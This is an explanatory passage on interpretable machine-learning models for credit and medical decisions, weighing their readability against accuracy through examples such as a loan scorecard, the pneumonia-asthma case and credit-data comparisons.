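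### Models built from named inputs

Another solution is to build a model whose rule people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that companies should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining inscrutable ones afterwards. An explanation that matched an inscrutable model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. With a readable model, the explanation is the calculation that produced the score.

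Lender A's four scores, for example, fit on a card with three deductions:

- low income: −4
- high debt: −6
- both together: a further −10

The card lists the interaction separately. An applicant can see that raising her income to the average would remove the first and third deductions, which total 14 points, and increase her score from 30 to 44.

Readable rules also make some mistakes easier to find. In the 1990s, a rule-based model trained on hospital records learned the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but the cause was that hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients in danger. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate, but the team decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned similar patterns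 that nobody could see.

A readable model can be about as accurate as an inscrutable one. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia problem with a model that adds up a separate curve for each named input, plus terms for some pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest, a much less readable method that combines many decision trees. In a 2018 competition organised by the credit-score company FICO, teams predicted repayment for about 10,000 people with home-equity loans. Rudin's team found that its readable model was within about one percentage point of the accuracy of the best inscrutable models, a difference that could be due to chance.

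A readable model can still be less accurate. In 2015, Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data, and several predicted default significantly better than logistic regression, the readable formula that lenders usually use. Losing even one percentage point of accuracy would matter to a large lender, since it would mean 1,000 more wrong predictions in every 100,000 applications. A lender should measure that loss by building both kinds of model on its own data before it claims that it needs the less readable one.

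Readable models may not improve the joint decision either. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see a simple two-input formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but they didn't follow the model more closely when it was right. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because the extra detail distracted them. A loan officer might likewise check the arithmetic on lender A's card and overlook a debt someone had typed with an extra zero.

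The approach also depends on inputs that people already have names for. The bank and the applicant can both use the concepts of income and debt, and either can look up the figures. A readable formula over the brightness values in a chest X-ray would explain nothing to a radiologist. Someone would first have to turn the image into named findings, which would leave out any pattern without a name, such as the tumour adipose feature before 2021.
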